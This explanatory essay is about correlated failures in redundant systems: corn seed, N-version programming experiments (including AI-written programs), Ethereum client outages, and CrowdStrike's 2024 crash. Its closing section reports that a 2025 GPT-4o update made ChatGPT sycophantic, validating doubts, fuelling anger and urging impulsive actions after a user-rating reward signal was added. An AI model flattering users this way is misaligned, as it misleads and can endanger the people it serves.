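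A rough estimate suggests that the savings and the loss were of similar size. Farmers grew about 66 million acres of corn in 1969, and hybrid seed averaged $13.70 a bushel. If a bushel plants four acres, they spent about $230 million a year on seed. Over ten years of wide use, the trait would have had to save $100 million a year to offset a $1 billion loss, a large share of total spending on seed. But by 1974 the price had risen to $25, which would add almost $190 million a year. Doyle attributes the increase to the difficulty of producing resistant seed. General inflation must explain some of it, so the trait may or may not have paid for itself.

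Balint-Kurti and Pataky reject the common view that breeders and seed companies made a grievous error, and regard the epidemic as an unusual and unlucky result of a useful advance. Hooker similarly argued in 1971 that breeders had no reason to suspect the cytoplasm, because resistance to almost all other known plant diseases depended on genes in the nucleus. Their ignorance is a good excuse for the companies, but it is also the best argument for planting some corn with normal cytoplasm every year. A company can't take specific precautions against a fault that nobody has imagined, but a field with a different cytoplasm may survive it anyway. Keeping the alternative only in storage is cheaper but doesn't protect the crop already planted.

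## Independently written programs that failed together: the Knight and Leveson experiment

A computer can run several designs of a program at once and compare their answers on every input. In 1977 the computer scientists Algirdas Avizienis and L. Chen proposed doing this to protect against design errors in software, a method now known as N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All N versions then run on the same inputs, and a voting program passes on the majority's output. A vote among three copies of one program wouldn't catch a design error, because all three would go wrong on the same inputs. But if three separately written programs go wrong on different inputs, the two correct ones outvote the faulty one.

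The gain depends on how often two versions fail together. If each of three versions fails on a share p of inputs, and they fail independently, the vote fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.1%, this is about 3 in a million, more than 300 times better than a single version.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known test of the method. Their paper *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes what Avizienis called the approach's "fundamental conjecture", that teams working independently are unlikely to leave similar errors that make two versions fail at once. If so, combining versions that had skipped the usual testing might even cut costs while raising reliability. Engineers already relied on the method in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) mentions the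 Airbus A310, which had two programs for its wing flaps, and railways around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work separately. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write their own version of a program for an imaginary missile defence system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether the echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same fault from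 every program.

The researchers then ran all the programs on one million random inputs, which they estimated was equivalent to about 20 years of real use. They compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Individually, the programs were good, with an average failure rate of 0.07%. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs.

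But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed. On 704 of these at least three failed, and on two inputs eight did. Some coincidences would occur even if the failures were independent. If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i, the probability P₀ that none fails on a given input is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). The probability P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum, over all the programs, of pᵢ times the product of (1 − pⱼ) for the others. Two or more therefore fail together with probability

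P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the number of joint failures expected under independence at 127, about a tenth of the actual number. The standard deviation is √(nP(1 − P)), or about 11, where n is the number of tests and P is the probability of a joint failure on each test under independence. The actual number was therefore 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

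Programs failed together even when their programmers worked about 3,000 miles apart. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs also failed on all 323. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

### Mistakes that several programmers made

The programs contained 45 faults, and about half of these involved two or more programs. In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, using a function the researchers had supplied for comparing numbers with limited precision. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes when the angle is near zero. The cosines of 0.1° and 0.2° differ by less than one part in 100,000, so a comparison with limited precision can give the wrong answer. This fault caused between 71 and 206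 failures in each of the four programs, though it made programs fail together on only eight inputs.

Another fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them, between the lines to the other two, is either 0° or 180°. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those.

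Programs could also fail together without sharing a fault. In their reply, Knight and Leveson report that many joint failures occurred because the same inputs triggered seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. An engineer comparing the programs line by line would have found no common fault to remove in these cases.

### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis and several former students objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming. They argued that a class project with a six-page specification, no required development method and too little testing did not represent the disciplined process they had developed at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In their own study, six teams wrote flight-control software from a 64-page specification. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

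Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults without measuring how often programs failed together, so it could not show that failures were independent. Its long specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. Their strongest evidence is a later experiment led by NASA, in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. The NASA group, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

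Students wrote the programs in all of these studies, and nobody knows whether professionals would share more mistakes or fewer. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, adds that the missile problem may be close to a worst case, because it combines many conditions with a logical OR. The output of an OR is true if any of its inputs is true, so an error in one condition changes the output only when all the other conditions are false. Suppose the others are all false on a share s of inputs, and two programs compute the condition wrongly with independent probabilities a and b. Their outputs are then wrong at rates sa and sb, and both are wrong together at a rate of sab. If the output failures were independent, the joint rate would be s²ab, so joint failures are 1/s times as common as expected, even though the underlying errors are independent.

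Avizienis's fundamental conjecture was only that joint errors would be improbable, which is a weaker claim than independence. In another paper from 1985, Avizienis and colleagues hypothesised that the errors would be uncorrelated, which was not true of these programs. The method did quite well by the weaker standard. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, groups of three of their programs had an average failure rate of 0.004%, about 18 times lower than single programs. But if the 27 programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the average for groups of three would have been about 0.0001%, more than 600 times lower than for single programs. For the NASA experiment, the table in the reply implies a 30-fold improvement, whereas Bishop reports a fourfold one.

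### Why independent programmers do not produce independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such dependence is almost unavoidable. Imagine everyone who might write a certain program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on input x. If a manager picks two of these programmers at random, the probability that both programs fail on x is θ(x)², since neither choice affects the other. In use, the inputs vary, so the overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs. By the definition of variance, this is

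E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, the probability of two programs failing together would be only (E[θ])², the square of the average failure rate. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Even if the programmers never met, their programs face the same hard inputs.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program has a probability θ = 0.5 of failing on a hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 1% × 0.5², or 0.25%, of inputs, which is 100 times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a shared cause behind half of each program's failures.

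Voting does not help in this example. On a hard input, each program is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the majority of any odd number of them. The system therefore fails on 0.5% of inputs, whether it has one version or 99. If θ were 0.6 on the hard inputs, voting would increase failures, because the majority of three versions would be wrong on 65% of those inputs, compared with 60% for a single version.

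If θ, the proportion of programs that fail on a given input, is below one-half for every input, adding versions to the vote reduces failures, but more slowly than it would if the programs failed independently. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, programs fail on 0.02% of inputs on average, and no more than a tenth of them fail on any one input. An engineer who assumed independence would calculate that five versions are enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but 17 are needed.

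### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers come from one population, so that the same inputs are hard for each of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the chances that programs written by methods A and B fail on input x, the two fail together with probability

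E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. Suppose programs written by method A fail half the time on a particular 1% of inputs, while those written by method B fail half the time on a separate 1%. Each program fails on 0.5% of inputs, as before, but a program from A never fails on the same input as one from B. This is better than independent failure and is the software equivalent of response diversity in ecology.

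Bishop describes real faults of this kind in nuclear reactor protection programs. When a certain function in one program failed, it always produced a 1, while the equivalent function in another program always failed by producing a 0. The correct answer was either 0 or 1, so at least one of the two was always right. But this was luck, discovered only afterwards. To arrange it in advance, a manager would have to know which inputs each method makes hard. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to distribute methods for certain systems in which one working version is enough, but they found no simple rule for a majority vote among three versions.

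### The same specification given to AI agents

In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They requested 69 programs, using five agent systems, 23 base models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, but at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs. About 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

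Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agent systems, so using different tools and languages did not prevent the agents from having difficulty with the same problem.

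Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for the method. However, one program accounted for more than half of all failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Voting did little against the shared mistake. The trios that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, and the worst failed on 419. The number of failing trios is consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs sharing one fault, which would make θ about 0.375 on those inputs. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, a vote among three programs reduces that only to about 0.32.

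### An error in the specification

Every version follows the same specification, so variety among programmers can't correct an error in it. If a specification gives a height in feet where the engineers meant metres, every program that follows it correctly will be wrong on the same inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is 1 for those inputs. This applies to any set of programs built to one specification, including those that run the Ethereum blockchain.

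Forty years after the experiment, Ron and colleagues found that Knight and Leveson's specification was ambiguous about which of two angles a program should measure. Some of the AI-written programs failed because of this ambiguity. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults they described came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

Testing tends to miss specification faults, because the testers work from the same document as the programmers. In one experiment with reactor software that Bishop reviews, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Having several teams helps if the specification is vague rather than wrong. When teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program, all the faults that remained came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements.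 Because the teams filled the gaps differently, five of these faults appeared in only one version, and two appeared in two versions.

Engineers can protect against a wrong specification by using systems that do the same job in different ways. A nuclear plant can stop its reaction with shutdown rods or with boron in the water, and an aircraft can estimate its speed with instruments that rely on different physical principles. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Airbus used diverse programs in the A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against them for the 777. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted conversation between the software engineers and the engineers who set the requirements, which Boeing relied on to catch errors in the requirements. Separating the teams makes shared programming mistakes less likely, but it can also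 make a faulty specification more likely.

### Three versions or one better one

Writing three versions costs up to three times as much as writing one, and the money could instead pay for more testing of a single program. Bishop compares the options with a simple formula. If each version has a probability q of being free of faults, the probability that at least two of three are fault-free is

q²(3 − 2q)

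At q = 50% the formula also gives 50%, so the two extra versions add nothing. At q = 90% it gives 97.2%, so the risk falls from 10% to 2.8%, and at 99% the risk falls by a factor of about 30. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that any two faulty versions fail together, but it still shows that voting helps most when the programs are already good. A developer with one program at 90% could do as well by raising it to 97.2% through testing.

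That may be hard, because testing has diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In a set of large IBM systems that Littlewood and colleagues cite, a third of the known faults would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. A second version can help to find such faults, because any disagreement between the versions reveals an error, and testers don't have to work out the right answer. In one experiment, comparing three programs found 31 of 33 faults. But programs that share a mistake agree, so this kind of testing can miss the most dangerous faults. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

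For the most critical systems, nobody can settle the question by measurement. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at that level. Littlewood and colleagues found too little public data to say whether diverse software is more reliable than a single program that costs the same.

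Language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, so the alternative to combining versions is now often to use a better model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models, none of them among the largest at the time, write programs for 224 contest problems. They discarded programs that failed basic checks. On average, 88% of the remaining programs passed every test, compared with 91% for votes among five programs. That improvement was 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell to 24% when all five came from one model. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made little difference. The best pair of models reached 97% when combined, but the stronger model in that pair reached 98% alone.

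A developer who knew which model was best would therefore have done better to use it alone. But developers often don't know this in advance, and Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity as insurance against a single program that turns out unusually bad. One of the AI-written missile programs passed all 200 acceptance tests and then failed on 10,469 of the million inputs, while no vote among three programs failed on more than 419.

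## Ethereum's competing programs: three failures and three outcomes

Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions that thousands of computers maintain together without a central operator. Like N-version programming, it relies on separately written programs that follow one specification, and on a vote. But each computer's operator chooses which program to run, so popular programs carry far more votes than unpopular ones.

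A validator is a participant who deposits ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, and earns rewards for proposing blocks of transactions and voting on them. Votes count in proportion to deposits. Every validator needs two programs, called clients. The execution client processes transactions and checks that each block is valid, while the consensus client exchanges votes with other validators and works out which chain of blocks to follow. In 2025 validators could choose from five main execution clients and six main consensus clients, written by different teams in several programming languages. Ethereum's developers encourage this variety so that a bug in one client does not determine what the whole network accepts.

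### One third and two thirds

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, each with room for one block, and 32 slots make an epoch of 6.4 minutes. A block becomes final after two successive rounds of voting in which validators with at least two-thirds of the deposits support its chain. This normally takes about two epochs.

Finality makes a block very expensive to reverse. If two conflicting blocks both became final, each would have at least two-thirds of the votes, so validators with at least one third of the votes (2/3 + 2/3 − 1) would have contradicted themselves by supporting both. Ethereum punishes these validators by slashing, which means destroying part of their deposits and expelling them.

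Finalising a block requires at least two-thirds of the votes. If a client with more than one-third of the votes fails and stops voting, the others cannot finalise blocks even if they all work, although new blocks still appear. If a client with more than two-thirds of the votes accepts an invalid block, its validators can finalise the invalid chain without anyone else.

Between these thresholds, neither side can finalise anything at first. After four epochs without finality, Ethereum begins to reduce the deposits of validators whose votes are missing, at a rate that rises with time. On the invalid chain, these are the validators with working clients. Edgington (2026), in *Technical Overview*, points out that this soon gives the faulty side more than two-thirds of the votes on its own chain. If the faulty client starts with 60% of the votes, the correct validators' deposits on that chain must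 shrink from 40% of the original total to 30%, a loss of a quarter, before the chain becomes final.

Because of the one-third threshold, a little diversity can be worse than none. If each client has a 1% chance of a fault that stops it, a network with a single client has a 1% chance of losing finality. With two clients of equal size, a fault in either one stops finality, so the chance rises to about 2%. With four equal clients whose faults are independent, at least two have to fail together, and the chance drops to 0.06%.

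### May 2023: one client's votes overload two others

Ethereum's main network lost finality on 11 May 2023 and again the next day. *Mainnet postmortems*, published by Offchain Labs, which develops the consensus client Prysm, traces the failure to votes for old blocks. Some consensus clients, including Lighthouse, cast such votes when their execution client stops responding. The votes are valid, but checking one may require another client to reconstruct the state of the chain at the time of the old block.

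Prysm stored these reconstructions to avoid repeating them, but the store filled up. Prysm then rebuilt the same state repeatedly until the computers running it could no longer do their other work in time. Teku, another consensus client, had the same weakness. The weakness had not shown up on the test network, partly because that network had only 457,000 validators. The main network had more than 560,000, so each reconstruction took more computation.

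Participation, the share of votes that arrive, fell to 40% on the first day and 30.7% on the second, the lowest level recorded on the network. Prysm alone could not account for the drop, since it had only about 33% of the network. Finality stopped first for four epochs and then for nine epochs (about an hour), and both times the network recovered without intervention. Offchain Labs estimated that validators lost 28 ETH in penalties and at least 55 ETH in revenue, less than 0.00015 ETH per validator.

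At the worst point, more than two-thirds of the votes were missing, yet no invalid chain became final. The overloaded clients had stopped voting, so they didn't agree on anything false. For a given share of the votes, a client that stops is much less dangerous than one that keeps voting incorrectly.

Lighthouse kept running because it discarded the troublesome votes. That was the better choice in May 2023, but Prysm's developers had a reason for processing them. If the network had split into rival chains, clients would have needed those votes to find the right one, and Lighthouse would have made matters worse by not passing them on. The two designs suited different emergencies, an example of what ecologists call response diversity.

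The incident also shows that diversity can itself create a danger. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, difficult inputs come from outside, and each program succeeds or fails on its own. Here, legitimate behaviour in one program produced the difficult inputs for another. A network that ran only Lighthouse would have discarded the votes and carried on. Testing each client separately can miss such a fault, and the number of combinations grows quickly as clients are added. Five execution clients and six consensus clients make 30 possible pairs, without counting the messages that different consensus clients exchange. Around an upgrade in December 2025, for example, the execution client Nethermind wrongly rejected a block while running with the consensus client Nimbus. According to *Post Fusaka issues summary*, the fault affected few users and seemed hard to reproduce.

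### Holesky, February 2025: three clients accept an invalid block

Holesky was a test network, where ETH has no value and developers try out upgrades before they reach the main network. On 24 February 2025 it switched to the Pectra upgrade, which required execution clients to read new validators' deposits from the deposit contract, a program on the blockchain that receives them. The contract has a different address on each network. ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* reports that the specification gave only the main network's address, and that nobody had a way to compare the clients' settings.

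Three of the five execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, missed deposits on Holesky because they had the wrong deposit contract address or none at all. When someone made a deposit, these clients accepted a block that failed to record it properly, while Erigon and Reth rejected the block. Validators running the three faulty clients had most of the votes. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025) quotes Tim Beiko of the Ethereum Foundation, who said three days later that only about 10% of the stake supported the valid chain.

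Separate code did not prevent the error because the fault was in a setting that the code depended on. The teams had all worked from the same incomplete specification, and several filled the gap with an unsuitable default. Having independent clients still helped expose the error, because Erigon and Reth had the right address and produced different results from the others. Developers found the cause within an hour. With only one execution client, the network might have gone on ignoring deposits until a user complained.

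The variety among consensus clients did not help either, because all of them rely on an execution client to judge whether a block is valid. The invalid block quickly passed the first of the two votes needed for finality. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that Lighthouse ignores any chain that does not include a block that has passed this vote. Even after the other teams had corrected the address, Lighthouse nodes remained stuck until their developers added a way to reject the bad block by hand.

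Validators who had supported the invalid chain also risked slashing if they switched, because their new votes could contradict their old ones. Clients contain safeguards that block such votes. The developers agreed to turn these off and let many validators be slashed together on 28 February, hoping to get enough votes onto the valid chain at once. Saulius Grigaitis, who develops the consensus client Grandine, objected that this needed "too much coordination", since the safeguards differed from client to client. The plan failed to bring votes for the valid chain to the two-thirds mark.

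Meanwhile, the lack of finality caused new faults. Clients normally discard or compress old data once blocks are final, so the data piled up. Lighthouse's disk use grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte on some machines. *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* (Beiko and Havel, 2025) mentions a machine running Prysm and Geth that used more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Nimbus coped well, but most of the separately written consensus clients struggled with a condition that none of their developers had tested for.

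The network finalised again on 10 March, after two weeks, when enough operators had moved to the valid chain. By then about a million validators had left or been slashed, according to *Holesky path forward*, and the exit queue would have lasted until June 2026. The Ethereum Foundation opened a replacement network, Hoodi, which Beiko (2025) announced in *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates*.

A developer using the name Radek argued on the February call that the main network could never use such a rescue, because its validators would not accept losing most of their deposits and Ethereum would not survive three weeks without finality. The main network was probably safe from this particular fault, because the specification did give its address. Holesky is better evidence of how hard it would be to recover from any fault that most validators share.

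The same upgrade also caused problems on a second test network, Sepolia, on 5 March. Beiko (2025), in *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update*, reports that a problem with the network's deposit contract stopped many execution clients from adding transactions to blocks. Geth's developers explain in *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports* that their client expected every record from the contract to have a size of 576, and produced empty blocks when it received records of size 32. Operators restored normal service in under seven hours. After these failures, the execution client teams began adding a common command that displays each client's settings, so anyone can compare them before an upgrade.

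### December 2025: a similar fault with fewer votes behind it

On 4 December 2025, hours after another upgrade, nearly all Prysm nodes on the main network became overloaded. As in 2023, they were reconstructing old states to check votes. This time the votes came from nodes that had probably fallen behind the rest of the network. Some of Offchain Labs' own machines tried to process the same old state more than 700 times at once. A change to Prysm had introduced the fault. That change had run on test networks for a month, but the votes that triggered the fault had not occurred there.

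Participation fell to about 75%, which was still above two-thirds, so the network kept finalising blocks. Over 42 epochs, 248 of 1,344 slots (18.5%) had no block, and validators missed about 382 ETH in voting rewards. Prysm already contained the remedy, but it was switched off by default. About an hour after receiving the first reports, Prysm's developers told operators how to switch it on, and participation was above 95% less than three hours later.

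The effects on ordinary users were small. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) describes how consensus clients stopped using outside services that assemble blocks, as they do whenever the network is unstable. Orders that normally travel through private channels then became public, and three users of the MetaMask wallet lost a total of about $49 to traders who exploited this.

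| Incident | Share of votes affected | Cause | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main network, May 2023 | Up to 69% missing | Prysm and Teku overloaded by votes for old blocks, some of them from other clients | Finality lost twice, for up to an hour |
| Holesky, February 2025 | About 90% not on the valid chain | Wrong or missing address in Geth, Nethermind and Besu | Invalid block accepted, two weeks without finality, network replaced |
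| Main network, December 2025 | About 20 to 25% missing | Prysm overloaded by votes for old blocks | Finality held, 18.5% of slots missed |

The two failures on the main network are the most informative to compare, because Prysm had a very similar weakness in both. In 2023 Teku shared the weakness, and finality stopped. In 2025 the other clients had enough votes to continue without Prysm, but by a margin of only about eight percentage points. Offchain Labs credits client diversity for this, and the arithmetic supports the claim.

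The outage also gave an unusually direct measurement of Prysm's share. In October 2025 ethereum.org's page *Client diversity* estimated that share at 31% of consensus clients. If 31% of the votes had disappeared, participation would have dropped from its usual 97% to about 67%, almost exactly the threshold. Participation fell by only 20 to 22 points, so Prysm probably had less than 31% of the votes. *Data Methodology* explains that nobody can be certain which client a validator runs. One common method counts computers, so a machine with a single validator counts as much as one with thousands.

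### Why operators choose the same client

In January 2024 a bug in Nethermind took about 8% of validators offline for up to four hours. The damage was slight, but the bug drew attention to Geth, which 84% of validators used at the time, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. If a fault had made Geth accept an invalid block, those validators could have finalised it immediately.

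Coinbase, one of the largest operators, said Geth had been the only execution client to meet its technical requirements since it began running validators in 2020 (Cointelegraph, 2024). Geth had also lost a rival of about equal popularity, Parity, whose founder stopped developing it after an attack on a related wallet froze 500,000 ETH. An operator who chooses the most thoroughly tested client reduces its own risk of an outage, but everyone bears the added risk to finality. American seed companies adopted T-cytoplasm for a similar reason.

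The penalties for missing votes give operators some reason to choose a less popular client. If a client with less than a third of the votes stops, finality continues, and its users miss their rewards and pay small penalties from their deposits until it works again. If a client with more than a third stops, its users also face growing deductions from their deposits after four epochs without finality. But these larger penalties apply only in a rare event, whereas operators notice a less reliable client every week.

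Concern about Geth seems to have reduced its use. By June 2026 Geth ran on about 40% of the execution nodes counted in Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics*, ahead of Nethermind at 27%, Reth at 15% and Besu at 12%. The use of consensus clients has become more concentrated, with Lighthouse on 55% of consensus nodes and Prysm on 21%.

Offchain Labs suggested that the December fault contributed to Lighthouse's growth. Its instructions for fixing Prysm were confusing, and it noted afterwards that Lighthouse might have more than 56% of the network. The timing makes it doubtful that the fault was the main cause. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) examined validators' requests to one service that supplies blocks. The share of slots whose proposers used only Lighthouse rose from 26% to 39% during 2025, while the share for Prysm alone fell from 28% to about 15%.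 Lighthouse use did not increase meaningfully in the two weeks after the outage, so most of the rise came earlier.

A better explanation may be Lighthouse's reputation for stability. Lighthouse kept running in May 2023, and after trying five consensus clients on Holesky, the Besu team decided to use only Teku and Lighthouse on test networks because they had been the most stable. If every operator responds to failures by moving to the most stable client, they all end up on the same one. By every available count, Lighthouse's share is now large enough that a fault like Prysm's would probably stop finality.

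Some operators avoid the choice by running several clients. LambdaClass' *Six months of ethrex in production* reports that RockLogic, which runs validators for the staking service Lido, uses five execution clients and six consensus clients. Other operators divide a single validator among several machines, but the machines do not necessarily run different clients. Data Always detected only one consensus client in 38% of a sample of slots from such validators.

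### What several clients cost

If every validator had used Lighthouse, there would have been no outage in December 2025. Using more clients exposes the network to more bugs, but each bug affects fewer validators. *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* lists at least 41 problems in 11 clients around the December upgrade. The bug in Prysm caused a large outage, while a bug in one of the less popular clients could have stopped that client completely without threatening finality. Nobody knew in advance which client would have the serious fault, so choosing one client for every validator would have been a gamble.

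Every upgrade also has to work in 11 programs, and each team has to defend its own against attackers. EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* reported in November 2026 that the Teku team handles roughly 100 vulnerability reports in a typical year, and that the number has risen sharply as AI systems get better at finding flaws. During the Holesky incident, the Besu team found that maintaining five different configurations took a lot of time when it had little to spare.

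Flaws that developers repaired in 2026 show that the danger of a fault depends heavily on where it lies. *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in July the Besu team fixed a set of weaknesses that could have made its nodes unstable, and that it published the details in August. Besu had about 12% of execution nodes, so even a complete failure would have left finality intact.

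Another flaw was in libp2p, a networking library that Ethereum's consensus clients use to exchange messages. Baxevanis (2026) reports in *The triage is the product* that AI agents working for the Ethereum Foundation's security team found a way to crash programs that use it. Debian's *CVE-2026-34219* places the flaw in the version for the programming language Rust. A connected computer could send a message with an enormous waiting time, and the program would crash when it later tried to add a few seconds to that time. Lighthouse is written in Rust and depends on this version. Its developer, Sigma Prime, had to issue three mandatory releases in four weeks in early 2026 to fix flaws in Lighthouse's networking dependencies. Clients in other languages use different versions of libp2p, but an attacker who crashed only the Lighthouse nodes could probably have stopped finality.

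## One faulty update reaches everyone: CrowdStrike in 2024 and GPT-4o in 2025

Ethereum's operators decide when to install a new version of a client. Many other programs update automatically, so their maker can send a change to every user within minutes. If the change is faulty, having many separate owners does not limit how many people receive it. Faulty updates spread this way to customers of the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 and to users of the chatbot ChatGPT in April 2025.

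### A rule for a value that did not exist

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Customers install its sensor on their machines, and part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it observe almost everything the computer does, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor's code fairly rarely. It also sends small files of detection rules, which the existing code reads. GovTech reports that CrowdStrike sent 10 to 12 of these updates on an average day, each to all users at once.

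CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a sensor version from February 2024, which added a check for attacks on the channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. The check's definition listed 21 input values, but the code supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because every rule accepted anything as the 21st value (a wildcard), so the sensor never had to read the missing value.

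On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that checked the 21st value in a list of only 20. The sensor tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

The 12 automated test cases had all used a wildcard for the 21st value, as had the first sets of rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April, which worked normally. A separate program checked the new rules against the definition before release, but the definition listed 21 values, so the program found nothing wrong. Trying the new rules on a single Windows machine would probably have revealed the fault.

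According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. It did not affect Mac and Linux computers, or machines that were offline for those 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call systems failed. The US House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *An Outage Strikes* (2025), cites an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

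Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it. CrowdStrike's driver loads early when Windows starts, so a computer could crash again before it downloaded the corrected file. Someone had to restart each machine in safe mode and delete the file. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that some machines had encrypted disks, and the outage had made the keys inaccessible. Microsoft released a tool that automated the steps, but Microsoft's *KB5042429* shows that staff still had to start each device from separate boot media, such as a USB drive.

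CrowdStrike introduced its own automated repairs on 22 July. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its level before the update by 24 July, and to about 99% by 29 July. These figures include sensors on machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in service by 24 July was probably lower.

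### Separate owners, one stream of updates

CrowdStrike's customers managed their own computers and could run the latest sensor version or stay one or two versions behind. They had no such choice about the new rules, which went to everyone at the same time. A cautious company's machines still crashed if its older sensor included the February check.

This arrangement fits Perrow's description of tight coupling, because customers could not delay the update and had little slack when it failed. Each customer was coupled to CrowdStrike rather than to other customers, so the boundaries between their networks, which can contain a spreading fault, gave no protection.

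CrowdStrike had only 17.7% of the market for this kind of security software. An Ethereum client with 17.7% of the votes could fail without stopping finality, because the other validators would keep voting. But an airline whose computers fail can't check in its passengers on another company's computers. CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the 500 largest American companies, so the failures mostly hit large organisations that many people relied on.

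At the hearing, Representative Bennie Thompson called for more diversity among suppliers. Such diversity would help an economy in which one airline can take another's passengers, but not an airline that has put one product on every machine. If an airline had split its computers evenly between two security products, about half would have kept working on 19 July, although the airline would also have been exposed to faulty updates from a second supplier.

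### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. The update caused no crashes, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

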